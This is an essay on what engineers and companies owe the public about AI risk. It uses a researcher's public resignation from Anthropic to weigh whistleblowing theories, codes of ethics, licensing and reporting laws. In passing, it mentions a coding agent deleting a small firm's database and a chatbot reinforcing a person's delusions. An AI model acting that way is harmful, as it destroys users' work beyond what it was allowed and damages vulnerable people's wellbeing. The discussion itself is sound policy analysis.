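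Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. To preserve evidence, they must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73 will have practical effect only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It would not cover a crash like Cruise's, because the EU regulates cars under separate laws. Article 55 already requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

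Even with these deadlines, much disclosure still depends on conscience. The American rules for frontier models focus on catastrophic risks, so they would usually not cover a coding agent that deletes one small firm's database or a chatbot that reinforces one person's delusions. The laws also deal much more with reporting to an authority than with telling the person who was hurt. A company can also meet a deadline with a report that leaves out the worst part, as Cruise did on 3 October, less than a day after the crash.

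## Jacob Coxon's resignation: what an individual engineer owes

Reporting laws bind companies, but a company can report a danger only if someone who works there speaks up. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and took his concerns straight to the public. In posts on X, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that is better than the best humans at everything. Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views within two days and criticized such posts for leaving the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

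### What Coxon said and what he gave up

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

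Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said private companies should not be making this decision alone.

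Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show whether he was right.

In the same interview, he conceded that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. But he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

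### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he believed the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

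Samuel Marks, who leads a model oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

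The case for staying is that a worried researcher does more good inside the company than outside it, and that if all the worried people leave, only the unworried will remain. Suppose a safety researcher's work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average, so she seems to have a duty to stay. But her presence may also reassure customers and regulators, and so help the company move faster. If her staying raises the risk by one in a million overall, she has an equally strong duty to leave. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even tell whether her staying raises or lowers the risk.

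The argument is stronger for Hubinger and Marks than it would have been for Coxon, because their job is to make models safer, while pretraining mainly makes models more capable. Every version of the argument is weakened by the fact that staff at any company can use it about every other company. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pressing on.

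Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered requests for comment, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

### What followed in Congress

Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described their plans as very preliminary. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had written with a Republican colleague to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of acting quickly.

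BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation drew a broader response than earlier warnings from AI companies' staff. The Republican senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune began work on the bill before Coxon resigned, so the resignation did not prompt it.

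Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Later that month, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which Congress has not passed. New York's city council also invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*). Many Democrats said they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority in either chamber, Solender reported.

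### When may an engineer go public, and when must one?

The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known answer in the early 1980s. He was writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. In his view, an employee may warn the public if three conditions hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
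2. The employee has reported the danger to an immediate superior.
3. The superior did nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

The employee must warn the public if two more conditions hold:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

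De George thought that loyalty to an employer matters and that public accusations can do unjust damage, so he set a high standard for when engineers are obliged to go public. He concluded that Ford's engineers had no such obligation.

The first condition refers to harm that the company "will" do, while Coxon warned of harm that might happen. Insisting on certainty would be unreasonable when the harm is extinction. A 10 percent chance over ten years is about 1 percent a year. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggests that a risk of death imposed on members of the public becomes intolerable at about 1 in 10,000 a year. If Hubinger is right, the risk is a hundred times that limit, and everyone alive is exposed to it.

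Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, with no record of past cases to support it. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, but this does not contradict either figure, because METR was assessing the models of July 2026, not those of 2030.

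The second and third conditions are harder to apply. Neither Nolan's article nor Mills's interview mentions any complaint by Coxon to a manager or the board. De George wanted employees to go through these channels because managers may not know about a danger and should have a chance to correct it. Anthropic's managers already knew that AI might cause extinction, and by Marks's account the senior staff were the most worried, so they would have learned nothing from a complaint about it. Reporting a particular skipped test might have led to a repair, but Coxon had not seen a test skipped.

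Whether Coxon meets the fourth condition depends on which of his claims needs proof. He said AI's builders privately fear it, and two of them confirmed this in public within a day. He also said the danger is real and the companies are behaving irresponsibly. He published no documents to support these two claims, and VandeHei and Allen called the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

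When he posted, Coxon also had little reason to expect success. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before and drawn far less attention. By De George's test, Coxon was not required to speak, but he was probably permitted to, if the second and third conditions need not be met when managers already know.

The fifth condition has an odd consequence when many people could give the same warning. Suppose 20 engineers could resign publicly, and each resignation has a 5 percent chance of leading to a new law. Each engineer can say that success is too unlikely to justify the sacrifice, and under De George's test none of them is obliged to resign. Yet if all 20 resigned and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

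### Davis's alternative: complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George's theory fits real whistleblowers badly. It treats them like passers-by who owe a stranger an easy rescue, although many lose their careers. It also requires them to prevent harm, but most fail, and some speak up only after the harm has happened. Roger Boisjoly, for example, one of the Morton Thiokol engineers who had opposed the launch of *Challenger*, gave his evidence to investigators after the astronauts had died.

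Davis instead based the duty on complicity, arguing that employees must speak because their own work contributes to wrongdoing. He set six conditions, which Coxon's case meets to different degrees.

| Davis's condition | Coxon's case |
|---|---|
| What the person reveals comes from work for an organisation | Met: he reported what colleagues said in private |
| The person belongs to it voluntarily | Met until he resigned |
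| The person believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing serious moral wrong | Met |
| The person believes that their work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak publicly | Probably met: pretraining makes models more capable |
| Both beliefs are justified | Disputed |
| Both beliefs are true | Disputed |

Davis's test requires the employee's belief to be justified, but it does not require documents that would convince a stranger. It also does not require a good chance of success, so the 20 engineers in the example could not excuse one another.

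The dispute is about what Anthropic was doing wrong. If the wrong was cutting corners on safety, Coxon's case fails, because he said he had not seen that happen. His case is much stronger if the wrong was exposing everyone to a risk of death that they never accepted, because careful safety work does not remove that wrong. Martin and Schinzinger's view of engineering as an experiment on the public supports this second reading. Anthropic's defenders would answer that other companies would impose the same risk, or a worse one, if it stopped. That may make Anthropic's choice the least bad one, but it does not give the public any say in it.

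Davis's theory requires people to reveal what they know, but not to resign. Hubinger and Marks also told the public what they believed, and kept their jobs. On this theory, they may have met the same duty as Coxon while giving up much less. If so, the colleagues most at fault are those who share the fear but have kept quiet.

### The advice in NSPE Case 16-5

In Case 16-5, a hypothetical considered by NSPE's ethics board, an engineer advises a carmaker on a driverless car as a member of its risk assessment team. The team has to recommend what the software should do when a crash is unavoidable and the car can protect either its passengers or people outside it. The board said the engineer should take a full part in the discussion, voice every concern and propose further study if needed.

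This is good advice for the start of a project. An engineer who resigned then would leave the team with one fewer critic, and further study might find a design that avoids the choice. The advice would have been useful at OpenAI in April 2025, when someone needed to design an experiment to test the testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

The opinion is less helpful once a company has listened to every concern, studied the question and decided to continue. Under NSPE's code, engineers must then notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority if overruling their judgement endangers life or property. A structural engineer can call the city's building department, which can close an unsafe building. Coxon had no equivalent, since no American agency had clear authority to stop a company from training a model that might be too dangerous. Posting on X was one of the few options he had,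 though a poor substitute for reporting to a regulator.

### Can a code create a duty?

Coxon's critics and defenders could both cite a code of ethics, but in the philosopher John Ladd's view, this would settle nothing. In *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics* (1980), he argued that ethics consists of open-ended, critical thinking, so no committee can decide an ethical question. Whether an act is wrong does not depend on whether a professional society has declared it wrong. Ladd also feared that a code would make professionals complacent, because they could obey its rules and stop thinking.

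Davis replied in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) that a code can create duties as a promise or a convention does. Nothing in morality requires people to drive on the left, but once everyone in a country does, driving on the right is wrong. A code is a similar agreement among engineers. Without one, an engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe design may lose the work to a less scrupulous colleague. If all engineers accept the same limits, each can refuse with less risk of losing work. An engineer who benefits from that protection, and from the trust that comes with the title, would be taking unfair advantage by ignoring the rules.

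Davis's reply succeeds against Ladd's general claim, but it depends on a real agreement existing. Many AI researchers were trained in mathematics or physics, belong to no professional society, and never accepted a code of ethics. They also lack the protection that is supposed to make the code fair. Davis's argument therefore does more to show that they have a reason to form such an agreement than that they are already bound by one.

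The evidence that codes change behaviour is weak. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the ACM's code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that each required an ethical decision. Some participants also received the code and an instruction to consider it, but their choices did not differ significantly from those of the other participants.

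The experiment's decisions were hypothetical, its participants risked nothing, and reading a code once is a slight intervention. The results therefore offer little evidence about what a code might do if an employer or a licensing board enforced it. Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño addressed that question in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), which combined earlier research on unethical decisions at work. After accounting for other influences, they found no detectable effect from merely having a code. Enforcing a code was associated with fewer unethical choices, although most of the underlying studies could not prove that enforcement was the cause.

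### Divided work and lost responsibility

Engineers with ethical concerns often cannot act on them. David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and other practitioners for *It's about power* (2023), and interviewed 21. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. What they could do depended on money, immigration status and their employer's incentives, and even relatively powerful engineers often failed to get problems resolved. People with strong concerns may have been more likely to take part, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are.

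How companies divide work can also keep the question from arising. In another 2023 study, Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, many of whom did not consider the harms listed in ethics guidelines to be theirs to prevent. AI products combine modules that many people work on. Someone who builds a general component does not know how others will use it, and those who use it had no part in building it, so each can sincerely say that the harm is someone else's responsibility.

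Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Social psychologists have found something similar in emergencies. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and then hear another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

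If five real listeners each had an independent 31 percent chance of getting help, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent. The victim would be no safer with five listeners than with one. Likewise, a company that asks everyone to watch for a danger may gain nothing over one that makes a single named person responsible for it.

Another excuse is that the work will continue anyway. Coxon asked other researchers whether they should just keep working for that reason. One researcher's departure will barely slow a large company, but every researcher can give the same excuse, and if they all left, the work would stop. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the example of a thousand torturers who each add an imperceptible amount to every victim's pain but together cause agony. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs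 to a set of acts that together do harm.

This suggests that much of an engineer's duty is to act with others. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, although it dropped that promise in 2025. In July 2026 more than 1,100 staff of leading AI companies asked the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). An engineer gives up much less by signing a petition than by resigning, and a company cannot easily replace a thousand researchers at once.

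### Licensing AI engineers

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that AI engineering should become a profession like medicine. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would develop technical standards together, and could face malpractice claims if their work fell below those standards.

The strongest reason for licensing is that it would make refusal effective. Suppose 100 engineers could do a dangerous piece of work, and each has a 95 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 refuse is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so the company will almost certainly find someone. If anyone who agreed could lose their licence, far fewer would agree, and the company could not legally hire an unlicensed engineer instead. A licensed engineer could also tell a manager that any other licensed engineer would refuse too, which is the kind of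 protection Davis had in mind.

The best objection to licensing is that a licence would certify knowledge that does not yet exist. Marks wrote that nobody can yet align such models dependably, and that existing methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". An examination would test opinions, or methods that next year's models may make obsolete. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 partly because it considered the idea premature. American licensing boards introduced a software engineering examination in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

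The objection is weaker against a narrower licence. Engineers already know how to calculate what 300 clean test runs prove, trace a hazard to its causes and preserve evidence after an accident. The people who approve a medical model or a driverless car could reasonably be required to demonstrate these skills. Such a licence would have done little about Coxon's main worry, because a company full of competent licence holders could still take part in a race.

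### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in 2024 from OpenAI, where he forecast the future of AI. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2026 that he left partly to speak more freely (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). When he left, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

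California's SB 53 protects some of the people who report dangers at companies that develop frontier models. The companies may not punish them or use contracts to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed it anyway.

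The protection is narrow in several ways:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably not qualify.
- It leaves out contractors. At Cruise, contractors were the first to see the evidence that the car had dragged a woman.
- It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public.
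- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government. It would not have helped Coxon either, because racing a competitor is legal.

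Supporters of stronger whistleblower protection can argue that it costs little and that legislators don't have to understand the technology to let the people who do speak. A bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect workers nationwide, including contractors, who report dangers from AI, even when the company has broken no law.

The main objection to whistleblower protection is that it helps only if someone can act on the report. An attorney general who hears that a model might be dangerous in three years has no obvious remedy. Companies also worry that employees will reveal trade secrets, or details that would help attackers, over an ordinary disagreement with a manager. That is a fair reason to direct confidential material to an authority rather than the public, as SB 53 does. It does not justify denying protection to contractors, or to engineers who find a danger while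 doing some other job.

### Placing the duty on companies

Anthropic decides how much computing power to use, how long to test and whether to release a model, while Coxon could decide only whether to keep working. The company can also see how the parts of the work fit together, and it can pay fines or compensate victims on a scale that no employee could. Placing the main duty on the company therefore seems fairer and more effective.

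Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly agrees. He has called for the government to vet the most advanced systems before release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Such a rule would also weaken the excuse that a less careful rival would take the lead, because it would bind every company in the country. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also said he favours both binding rules and voluntary steps to slow down, Nolan reports.

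One difficulty is that the Trump administration has resisted limits on AI and stresses the need to stay ahead of China, which an American law would not bind. Legislation is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

The deeper objection is that a company can act only through people. If the law requires Anthropic to test a model but makes none of its thousands of employees answerable for the tests, the duty can go unmet. American financial law addresses a similar problem by requiring a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its accounts personally, and since 2002 they have faced prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A similar rule for AI could require a named executive to sign the safety case for each new model, and a named engineer to sign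 each part of the evidence.

Signatures would also clarify what the other engineers owe. They would have to tell the signatories honestly what they tested and what worried them, refuse to sign claims they do not believe, and report to an authority if the company submits a false case. A junior researcher can do all of this without resigning or becoming famous. Few would then face Coxon's choice, and those who did could cite a signed document.
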